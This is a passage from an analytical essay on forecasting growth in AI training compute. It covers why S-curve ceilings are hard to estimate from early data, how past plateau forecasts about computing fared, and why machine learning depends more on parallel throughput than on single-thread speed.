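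d × e^(−gd)

which is largest when d = 1/g. With Epoch AI's estimates of threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, g is about 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months. Training runs should reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The next table shows what happens to training compute as these sources of growth end.

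| What still grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and training length | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months | 3.6 years |
| Price-performance, at the rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 12 years |
| Price-performance, at the slower long-run rate | 1.35-fold | 2.3 years | 15 years |

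Starting from a slightly lower growth rate changes little. At 4.5-fold a year, compute doubles every 5.5 months, and if only a 1.4-fold annual gain in price-performance remains, it doubles about every two years. If training runs stopped getting longer, the change would barely show on a graph, since developers could offset it with somewhat larger clusters. The change would be obvious if spending stopped growing, because the doubling time would roughly quadruple.

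*Slowdown After 2028*, which expects such a change, measures recent growth by comparing the machines used for training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. That would raise total throughput about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of the growth comes from buying more chips, since their number rises about 19-fold and the speed of each about eightfold.

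If price-performance improves by 49% a year, training compute would keep growing even if spending on each run stayed flat. Spending would have to fall by a third every year for that growth to stop.

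## Can early data show where an S-curve will flatten?

Physics and budgets leave the ceiling for computing very uncertain, and fitting an S-curve to early growth data doesn't reveal it. At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 5% below a pure exponential, and ordinary measurement errors hide a gap of that size. The ceiling starts to show in the data around the curve's midpoint, when the growth rate has already halved.

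### The size of the signal

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, which it follows closely at the start:

E(t) = K e^(r(t − t0))

In terms of E, the logistic formula becomes y = E / (1 + E/K). Dividing both sides by E gives

y/E = 1 / (1 + E/K) = 1 − y/K

so the curve falls short of its exponential by exactly the fraction y/K. The shortfall is 5% at 5% of the ceiling and 50% at the midpoint.

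On a logistic curve, the continuously compounded growth rate falls by y/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached, because dy/dt = r y (1 − y/K). At 5% of the ceiling, growth that began at 100% a year has slowed only to about 93%.

When y/K is close to zero, the ceiling K almost drops out of both formulas. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) therefore calls the ceiling "non-identifiable" from early data, although the growth rate can still be estimated.

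### Two ceilings, ten times apart

Suppose that growth begins by doubling every year from a level of 1, and that the ceiling is either 100 or 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.85 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the two curves are 7% apart, and an error of a few percent in each reading can hide that gap. But one curve has a ceiling ten times as high as the other's, and reaches its midpoint after 10 years rather than 6.6.

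A real forecaster has a harder task, because nobody knows the starting growth rate exactly. Over the first three years, an exponential that grows 95.6% a year starts and ends level with the lower curve and never differs from it by more than 1.6%. If each reading had an independent error of 5%, a forecaster would need more than 400 readings in those three years to detect the bend at two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the task as telling apart two exponentials with almost the same growth rate.

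If the readings had no error, three would be enough to calculate the ceiling. The next table keeps the lower curve's values for years 1 and 2, varies the year 3 value, and gives the ceiling of the logistic curve through each set of three points.

| Error in the last reading | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% too low | 27 |
| 2% too low | 48 |
| 1% too low | 65 |
| None | 100 |
| 1% too high | 218 |
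| 2% too high | no ceiling |

In the last row, growth appears to be speeding up, so no logistic curve fits.

Fits to real data can be just as sensitive. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fits logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Dropping the most recent days changed the result much more than dropping the earliest ones. Yet every curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data (R² above 0.99), so a close fit to past data doesn't show that the estimated ceiling is right.

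### How much of the curve a forecaster must see

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured these errors by fitting about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with random noise. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb: if the data cover at least half the range of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

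Debecker and Modis (2020) report in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* that, with data from only the first fifth of the curve, a fit with a 10% lower growth parameter r can have a ceiling twice as high. The relative growth rate on an S-curve is r times the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, so at 20% of the ceiling it is 0.8r. If the ceiling were twice as high, the same level would be only 10% of it, and the rate would be 0.9r. Lowering r by 11% makes the two rates equal at that point, so early data can't easily distinguish the two curves.

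Fits that include some of the middle of the curve still estimate the ceiling poorly. In one test with data from the early and middle parts, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an "extremely wide" confidence region for the ceiling.

The rule of thumb is also close to a best case, because Debecker and Modis simulated data that really did come from a logistic curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) is stricter and finds that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data span the inflection point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found this pattern in Zika outbreaks in Brazil, where estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point.

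Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Modis, who had fitted more than 15,000 logistic curves to historical data, warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs are generally biased this way. He compensates by trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though within his stated margin of error. For computing, this bias would make a plateau look closer than it is.

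### A bend without a plateau

Even a visible bend doesn't show that a plateau is coming. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The curve had already begun to bend, but the model gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring the epidemic to a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow it down. The 95% range ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially at a lower rate.

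Active cases did peak, around 18 April. The peak doesn't refute the forecast, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data generated by their own model. They chose parameters under which the epidemic would not come under control, but the fit still gave a 3% chance that it would. The possible paths also varied widely, and adding more data did not always narrow the range.

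A bend in the growth curve is ambiguous for computing, as it is for an epidemic, even though computing's growth doesn't depend on lockdowns. Castro and colleagues point out that logistic models cannot represent growth that slows without stopping, because the formula includes a ceiling. Fitting only a logistic curve therefore rules out in advance a slower exponential, the path that single-thread speed took after 2003.

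The ceiling also depends on how growth slows. In the logistic formula, the factor (1 − y/K) slows growth a little at first and more as y rises. Other S-shaped curves replace y/K with a different function. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares several curves that start with the same value and slope. The logistic curve levels off at 1, and others level off at 0.5, two-thirds or 2.

The curve that levels off at two-thirds grows exponentially until it is halfway to the ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point would show no trace of the limit. Limits on computing could work the same way. A limited electricity supply, for example, need not slow construction until the spare power runs out.

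### A test on single-thread speed

Single-thread speed allows an out-of-sample test because its growth appeared to have almost stopped by 2018. Thompson (2020) shows processor performance growing 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, down from 52% a year until 2003. Hennessy and Patterson estimated 3.5% for the later period.

Someone who believed in a logistic curve in 2018 could have calculated the ceiling from the first and last rates. In the exponential formula, growth of 52% a year means r = 0.419, and growth of 3.5% means r = 0.034. So

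1 − y/K = 0.034 / 0.419 ≈ 0.08

and single-thread speed would have been at about 92% of its ceiling. Processors could then have become only 9% faster, ever. Thompson's figure of 4% gives about 10%.

They passed that ceiling quickly. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) estimates that performance on the SPEC integer tests has grown 10.5% a year since 2017. At that rate, the remaining 9% would take about ten months, and the total gain over eight years would be 2.2-fold. Programs that use several cores may account for some of that gain, but AMD's and Apple's single-core Geekbench scores have also risen by far more than 9% since 2020.

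Part of the error came from the 3.5% figure, since revised to 9%. The table shows how much the choice of growth rates affects the result.

| Growth rates used | Position on the curve | Gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 52% falling to 3.5% (textbook, 2019) | 92% of the ceiling | 9% |
| 52% falling to 9% (textbook, 2026) | 79% | 26% |
| 26% falling to 10.5% (Shape of Code) | 57% | 75% |

The last row starts from a lower rate because Shape of Code tracks average systems. All three rows describe much the same history, yet the remaining gain is eight times as large in the last row as in the first. Even with better growth rates, a logistic curve would not fit, because single-thread speed has grown too much since 2003.

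### Choices that move the ceiling

The usual way to fit a curve is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data. When a quantity rises from 1 to 100, a 5% error grows from 0.05 to 5, and its square becomes 10,000 times as large. A fit to the raw values therefore depends almost entirely on the latest data. Fitting the logarithms instead gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

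Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has no ceiling. The first five readings are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but a 10% error makes the sixth 28.8 instead of 32. The best logistic fit to the raw values has a ceiling of about 100, while the best fit to their logarithms has a ceiling of about 165. Both ceilings result from the one bad reading, and fitting to the logarithms instead of the raw values raises the estimate by more than half.

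Castro and colleagues used logarithms because the ordinary scale would have given too much weight to later dates. Modis often weights recent data heavily because this usually raises the estimated ceiling, which offsets the bias towards low estimates. The better choice depends on where the errors come from. Errors in benchmark scores and chip counts tend to grow with the quantity measured, which favours logarithms.

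Some errors don't average out on either scale. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, link successive versions of the SPEC tests by multiplying old scores by a constant. This left between 18% and 30% of the variation in the new scores unexplained. If the constant is 5% too low, every converted score is 5% too low relative to the new ones, and collecting more scores won't remove the error.

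A forecaster also has to decide whether to fit the curve to yearly additions or to the running total. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly and cumulative revenue and got "dramatically different" forecasts. For AI chips, a logistic curve fitted to installed capacity implies that additions, apart from replacements, will peak at the curve's midpoint and then fall towards zero. A logistic curve fitted to additions implies that they will level off at their highest rate while capacity keeps growing.

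### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Even a correct ceiling for one technology may not be a ceiling for computing. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling m times as high as the last, and their midpoints are T years apart. The total is the sum, over all whole numbers n, of

mⁿ / (1 + e^(−r(t − nT)))

Each technology is always at m times the level its predecessor had T years earlier, so the total grows by a factor of exactly m every T years. The total therefore follows an exponential with a repeating ripple, even though every technology in it levels off. The sum is finite only if m is greater than 1 and less than e^(rT), so each technology must start out growing faster than the total.

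Successive S-curves can add up to almost steady growth. If each technology starts by doubling every year, reaches its midpoint five years after the previous one and has a ceiling ten times as high, the total grows by between 57% and 61% every year. Nobody could see the separate S-curves in a graph of the total. With longer gaps between technologies, growth alternates between fast and slow periods, and a slow period can look like the final plateau.

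The exponential lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving, each with a ceiling higher than the last by the same factor. If that factor shrinks towards 1, the total can become one large S-curve, which Modis describes as a cascade of smaller ones. The series of new technologies can also end for economic reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of engines, each improved until it reached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

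The successor's sales or performance are therefore more informative than the shape of the total. In the example above, the next technology already provides 29% of the total when the current one reaches its midpoint. If no successor is visible by then, growth will probably slow, even if the total has followed an exponential so far.

### When the ceiling is known from elsewhere

Outside knowledge of the ceiling makes a forecast much more useful. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, and an estimate of how many people each case infects can lower the ceiling further. Knowing when the turning point will come also helps. In Brazil, mosquito numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the turning point of the Zika epidemic probably had to come before then.

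When the ceiling K is known, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends extending the exponential and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. For a logistic curve, the lag at the midpoint is exactly one doubling time, because the matching exponential reaches K when the curve reaches K/2. At the recent growth rate of AI capacity sold per quarter, this doubling time is about nine months.

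For computing, the most useful ceiling may be a limit on spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres is now close to 1% of world output. If it is growing by 70% a year, as the big cloud companies' capital spending is, and follows a logistic curve, its midpoint depends on the largest share of output that investors will ever commit.

| Highest share of world output | Years until the midpoint |
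|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 5.3 |

These shares are guesses, but a fourfold range in the ceiling moves the midpoint by only about three years. Economists also don't need to fit a curve to debate what share is plausible. The result would apply only to spending.

When forecasters lack such knowledge, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, the chance that a trend that has lasted a years will end within the next x years is x/(a + x). The essay dates the rapid scaling of AI from 2019, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Counting from 2010, when the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute began, gives 11%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting date, and the rule ignores everything known about chips, electricity and money.

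## How have past forecasts of a plateau fared?

Forecasters who expected growth in some part of computing to slow have often been right, but those who named a ceiling or a date have usually put the ceiling too low or the date too early. Forecasts that assumed exponential growth would continue have also been wrong by large margins. In 2001, for example, Intel's Pat Gelsinger predicted processors running at 10 to 30 GHz. Failed forecasts of a plateau are therefore not, alone, evidence that growth will continue exponentially.

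### Modis's ceilings

Theodore Modis, the physicist who helped measure the errors of S-curve fits, has also used such curves to criticise the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "singularity", a burst of extremely rapid technological change, around 2045. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) argued that every real exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. He estimated how close three trends were to their ceilings when people began to call their growth explosive. World population was at 8% or 28% of its ceiling, depending on when the explosion began, American oil production at 10% and transistor counts at about 3%. He concluded that a trend at that stage has less than a hundredfold growth left.

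This reasoning is partly circular, because two of the three ceilings were themselves forecasts. For transistors, Modis started from a remark by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that limits were at least five chip generations away. Five doublings would be a 32-fold increase, but Modis expected less because growth would slow.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) expected a lower ceiling than he had a few years earlier. He allowed three more generations, or less than an eightfold gain, and fitted a curve that he forced to level off by the late 2020s. The newest chip on his graph was Intel's Poulson, with 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling below 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, from 2023, has 92 billion on a single piece of silicon. Growth in transistor counts did slow, as Modis expected, but only after the counts had reached several times his ceiling.

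His forecast for the internet also fell short. In the same chapter, Modis put the ceiling for internet users at 72% of Americans and 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. He expected about a decade of slow growth before another wave. By 2024 more than 90% of Americans and about two-thirds of the world's population were online, so the share outside the United States and the European Union must have been above 60%.

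A forecast about AIDS did much better. Modis fitted a logistic curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, as a share of all deaths. The curve levelled off at 2.3% in the 1990s, and later data followed it closely until better drugs brought deaths down. Many forecasters at the time expected far more deaths.

Modis has also fitted curves to the rate of change in history, using "milestones" such as the printing press and the transistor. He treats all major milestones as equally important and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so milestones that are closer together count as bringing more change. In 2012, an exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. The logistic fit put the next one in 2033 and the peak of change in the mid-1990s.

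The exponential fit failed completely, and the logistic one has not held up well either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. His new fit, which covers only human history, puts the peak at about the present and the next milestone around 2050. The estimated peak has moved by almost three decades. The data are also subjective, since ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 milestones, which Modis then checked and edited.

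### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, described five technologies that computing had relied on during the 20th century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limits, the pressure to find a successor grew. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional computing to take over.

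Kurzweil named the successor technology in advance, which made his forecast better than a general promise that some replacement would appear. He was roughly right about the direction, but early. SemiAnalysis divides the history of Moore's law into three stages: shrinking transistors drove growth until about 2005, larger chips with more cores drove it until about 2020, and manufacturers then began to stack circuits vertically. For most of the period in which Kurzweil expected a new technology, the old one kept improving through parallelism.

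Modis replied that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries. In his model, the waves get longer until the large curve reaches its midpoint and then get shorter. If a computer maker began changing its product names three times as often, he would conclude that the underlying technology was about 87% exhausted. But the number of stable elements is fixed, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on the number of ways to compute. Companies may also release products faster because competition has increased.

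Modis reads Kurzweil's trend for supercomputers as reaching 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s in 2045 and eventually passing 10⁵⁰, while he puts the ultimate ceiling below 10²⁵. Whose forecast looks closer today depends on what counts as a supercomputer. If the record on the 64-bit Linpack test, now LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, kept growing 36% a year, it would be less than 1/800 of Kurzweil's trend in 2045.

AI data centres show the opposite. The largest known one has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, or about 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. If the record grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach Kurzweil's figure for 2045 in about 2032 and pass Modis's ultimate ceiling in about 2035. But neither man specified 8-bit arithmetic, and growth may not stay that fast for that long.

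Kurzweil also thought that growth in price-performance was speeding up. Modis objected that Kurzweil got this pattern by dividing a rising performance curve by a falling price curve, and that nothing guaranteed it would continue. The pattern did not continue, at least for a while. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites estimates that computation per dollar had doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the decade before the paper was written.

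### Dated ends of Moore's law

The table lists some dated forecasts of the end of Moore's law.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore, as Modis reports | 1995 | five more generations, or about 2005 |
| Ray Kurzweil, for flat chips | 2001 | 2011 to 2016 |
| Ray Kurzweil, as Modis reports | 2005 | before 2020 |
| Theodore Modis | 2012 | late 2020s |
| Robert Colwell | 2013 | 2020 to 2022 |

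Moore was sometimes more cautious than the table suggests. In his 1995 paper *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he left predictions to his audience and said only that staying on the trend was not getting any easier.

Colwell's forecast has held up best. He ran the microsystems office of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, reports that Colwell expected the number of transistors on the same area of silicon to stop doubling every two years at the 7-nanometre generation. On Nvidia's largest chips, the number of transistors per piece of silicon doubled only every 2.9 years between 2016 and 2024, so the two-year pace had ended there.

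Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers have moved on to generations they label 3 and 2 nanometres. Forecasts that the two-year doubling would end were therefore right, but forecasts of a ceiling soon afterwards were wrong. Epoch AI's projection of a plateau for graphics processors between 2027 and 2035 is too recent to judge.

### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

In *AI and Compute*, published at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser examined a trend that OpenAI had reported in 2018. Since 2012, the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than elevenfold a year. They argued that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so. They gave three reasons.

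The first limit was cost. At Google's rental prices, training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost at least $1.65 million, and training a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. The table shows when, on that trend, a single model would have cost more than some very expensive projects.

| Cost of one training run equals | Date on the trend line |
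|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire output of the United States | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would barely have helped. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move by only 11 months.

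Lohn and Musser also expected a shortage of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, a figure they thought was probably too high. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed all of these processors for three years. Even a tenfold error in the estimate would have moved the date by only a year.

The remaining problem was coordinating the processors. Microsoft and Nvidia had trained the language model Megatron-Turing NLG on 4,480 graphics processors. Each copy of the model took up 280 of them, with each layer split across eight processors, and eight copies ran in parallel on different data. The processors had to keep exchanging results, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts doubted that developers could spread such models over many more chips.

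The elevenfold trend did break. In Epoch AI's data, training compute rose about 1,600-fold in five years, from 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. But Grok 4 used less than 1/150 of the compute that a model on the old trend would have used. An earlier essay, *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had found that a model on the trend line would need about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

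But growth did not keep slowing. Epoch AI finds fivefold yearly growth since 2020, which seems close to the earlier long-run rate. Lohn and Musser report a 600,000-fold increase from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model at the start of the trend, to GPT-3, or about 5.7-fold a year over less than eight years. The elevenfold rate came from a surge within that period, and the slowdown they noticed was mostly the end of that surge.

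Coordinating chips was less of an obstacle than Lohn and Musser feared. They estimated that a model 100 times as large as GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI trained the real GPT-4 later in 2022 with about half as much compute. It used roughly 24,000 chips, more than five times as many as Microsoft and Nvidia had used. Lohn and Musser had also expected researchers to rely less on extra compute and more on better algorithms and narrower applications. Companies did improve their algorithms, but they also kept buying more compute.

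### Chau's peaking S-curve

Brian Chau's 2023 essay applied the S-curve to machine learning as a whole. He thought that much of the progress in hardware had come from changes that companies could make only once. They had moved from ordinary processors to graphics processors, then to chips designed for machine learning, and had written low-level code for the most common operations. Chau compared the old, inefficient arrangement to a nuclear power station that lights a giant torch, which then shines on solar panels. Removing the torch saves a great deal of energy, but it can be done only once.

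He also thought specialisation would hold back new ideas. Programmers tune their code to the operations that existing models use, so a model that needs different operations runs slowly at first. In the benchmarks he cited, improvements in industrial chips had peaked with Nvidia's P100 and V100, from 2016 and 2017, and newer hardware gave somewhat less performance per dollar. With training costs rising steeply as well, he concluded that AI progress was slowing or close to it.

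A reader who replied below the essay accepted that parallelism had driven much of the progress but saw no strong evidence that it was reaching a barrier. The reader argued that the benchmarks covered only four chips, while performance per dollar had doubled every two or three years for nearly two decades. They added that newer kinds of model were easier to spread across many chips, and that companies would spend much more if AI became profitable.

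So far the reply has been closer to the truth. Performance per dollar has kept rising, so the decline Chau saw did not continue. Cost has not held companies back yet either. Anthropic alone now spends on computing at an annual rate above the $30 billion he cited for a single very large model. Progress in the models has not slowed. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability had gained six points a year.

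Chau's forecast covers the ten years to 2033, so it could still come true. His concern about cost resembles Epoch AI's doubts about whether spending can keep growing at its present pace. But his claim that progress was already slowing, or was about to, was wrong.

### Do other technologies follow S-curves?

Clayton Christensen suggested in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a study of the disk drive industry, that a forecast that a technology was maturing could itself cause a lack of progress, because a company that expects little further improvement stops investing in it. Disk drive components improved along S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different companies, and some companies got far more out of an old component than their rivals did. Companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving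 the old ones.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the single S-curve against the performance of 14 technologies in four markets. The results contradicted it. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump sharply. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, and others never did.

When a technology improves in steps, a flat stretch is weak evidence that it has reached its ceiling. A recent example is the price-performance of AI chips, which was flat for a time before the switch to Blackwell. A sample of 14 technologies is enough to show that not every technology follows an S-curve, but it can't show how often such steps occur in general.

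Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared formulas by how well they predicted data they had not seen. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), they used cost and production records for 62 technologies. They fitted each of six formulas to the early part of a record and tested it on the later part. The most accurate was Wright's law, with a version of Moore's law close behind:

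Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

Moore's law: cost = B e^(−mt)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced, t is time, and B, w and m are constants fitted to the data. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. If production grows exponentially at rate g, its formula becomes B e^(−wgt), so both laws predict the same steady decline.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If chip makers sold the same number of AI chips every year, total production would take longer and longer to double. Wright's law would then predict that cost falls ever more slowly, while Moore's law would predict that it keeps falling at the same rate. A halt in spending could therefore also slow improvement in price-performance. None of these formulas includes a minimum cost, so the study didn't test S-curves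 directly, but it does show that formulas without a minimum can forecast well.

### Real plateaus and false alarms

Some plateaus are real and last a long time. The airspeed record has stood since 1976. The limit was not physical, since the X-15 rocket plane had flown more than twice as fast in 1967, though a bomber had to carry it into the air first. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that transport was at the top of its S-curve, and explained that communication now met many of the needs people used to travel for.

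Forecasts of solar power show the opposite error. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that the yearly growth in solar installations would level off, and installations exceeded the projections each time. The agency based its main scenarios on government policies, so they were not pure forecasts, but many readers treated them as forecasts. Astral Codex Ten ranks them second in its list of false alarms, behind a Wharton team's fit to AI capabilities and ahead of the United Nations' projections for falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but birth rates in several countries continued to fall at the same pace.

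These examples come from a critic of premature plateau forecasts, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. A fair count would also include correct forecasts of a slowdown and exponential trends that didn't last, such as OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. Nobody seems to have made such a count for computing.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, proposed the "as long again" rule in May 2026 for people who have no model of what drives a trend. In his example, a visitor who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, but if another geyser erupted ten minutes ago, it is quite likely to erupt again within the hour.

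The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be the trend's age and f the share of its life that has passed, so that its total length is a/f. The trend ends within the next x years if a/f is less than a + x, which means that f is greater than a/(a + x). If every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is

1 − a/(a + x)

For the seven years since 2019, this gives Alexander's 22% chance that the scaling of AI ends within two years (1 − 7/9).

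This result depends on what "about as long again" means. Under this formula, seven more years is the median, so the trend is as likely to end before then as after. The average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". If that is taken literally, a distribution of the same family (a Pareto distribution) would raise the chance that the trend ends within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

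Few people pay attention to a technology until it has grown a great deal, so the present may not be a random moment in its life. If people notice a trend only in the second half of its life, and f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the chance that the trend ends within two years doubles.

| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|
| The present is a random moment | 22% | 7 years |
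| The average time left is seven years | 40% | 2.9 years |
| People notice only in the second half | 44% | 2.3 years |
| The risk is the same every year, with an average of seven years left | 25% | 4.9 years |

The rule can also be too pessimistic if people date a trend from when they noticed it, because they then underestimate its age and so overestimate the chance that it will end soon.

The result also depends on what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, counting from its last change. Progress on Epoch AI's index of capabilities last changed shape in September 2024, 20 months before he wrote. The rule then gives a chance of 24/(20 + 24), or 55%, that it changes again within 24 months. The 2024 change was an acceleration, so the next one need not be a slowdown.

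Single-thread speed grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. In 1990, the rule would have put the median end of this growth in 1994, nine years too early, and in 2000 it would have put it in 2014, 11 years too late. The rule predicts too early an end during the first half of a trend's life and too late an end during the second, so it can be right on average while being badly wrong in any particular year.

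The rule doesn't count against Chau either. In 2026, it gives a seven-year-old trend even odds of ending by 2033, when his ten-year period ends.

Knowing a trend's causes can be far more useful than knowing its age, as Alexander himself emphasises. When Lohn and Musser wrote in early 2022, the 3.4-month doubling was a little over nine years old, so the rule would have given it a 30% chance of ending within four years. Their cost estimates made an end within that time almost certain, because if the trend had continued, a single model would have cost about as much as US annual GDP.

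## Does machine learning need faster threads or only more of them?

Machine learning mainly needs more throughput, which is why it kept advancing while growth in single-thread speed slowed. Some of its work has to happen in order, but most of that runs on AI chips, where memory and network speed matter more than single-thread speed. Slow growth in single-thread speed mostly affects AI agents, which spend part of their time waiting for ordinary processors to run programs.

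### A fixed task and a growing one

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra processors can speed up a fixed task:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

N is the number of processors, and s is the share of the running time on one processor spent on work that must be done in order. If a program takes an hour on one processor and 5% of that time is serial, those 3 minutes remain however many processors share the other 57, so the program can run at most 20 times faster.

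John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with larger machines usually take on larger problems. With 100 processors, they could still run the program for an hour but do 100 times as much parallel work in the 57 minutes. One processor would need 5,703 minutes to do the same work, so the speed-up is 95. Gustafson's formula for the speed-up with N processors is s + (1 − s)N, where s is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine.

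| Processors | Speed-up for a fixed task | Speed-up if the task grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| No limit | 20 | no limit |

Gustafson's version assumes that the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. Faster threads help in both cases. A thread twice as fast would halve the 3 serial minutes and raise Amdahl's limit to 40 times the original speed.

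Machine learning has mostly followed Gustafson's pattern. Developers have used the growth in training compute since GPT-3 to train more capable models rather than to train GPT-3 in a few minutes.

### Why training escaped the slowdown

Most layers of a neural network multiply their input by a large matrix of parameters. In an example from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), based on the language model Falcon-180B, one graphics processor multiplies a 6,144 × 12,288 matrix of parameters by a 12,288 × 2,048 matrix of data. The result contains 12.6 million numbers, and none of them depends on another, so the chip can calculate them all at once. Nvidia's A100 does the 155 billion multiplications in about a millisecond, while a single thread that did one per tick at 5 GHz would take 31 seconds.

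Networks also apply simple functions to individual numbers, but in a large language model these take only about a ten-thousandth as many operations as the matrix multiplications. Chips designed for matrix multiplication can therefore perform nearly all the operations.

Developers can divide that work further by giving groups of chips different training examples, splitting each matrix or putting different layers on different chips. The last method can leave chips idle because layers have to run in order. If ten groups of chips each hold a tenth of the layers and the data pass through in one piece, each group is idle 90% of the time. Cutting the data into 90 pieces that follow one another, as on an assembly line, reduces the idle time to 9%.

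### When larger batches stop helping

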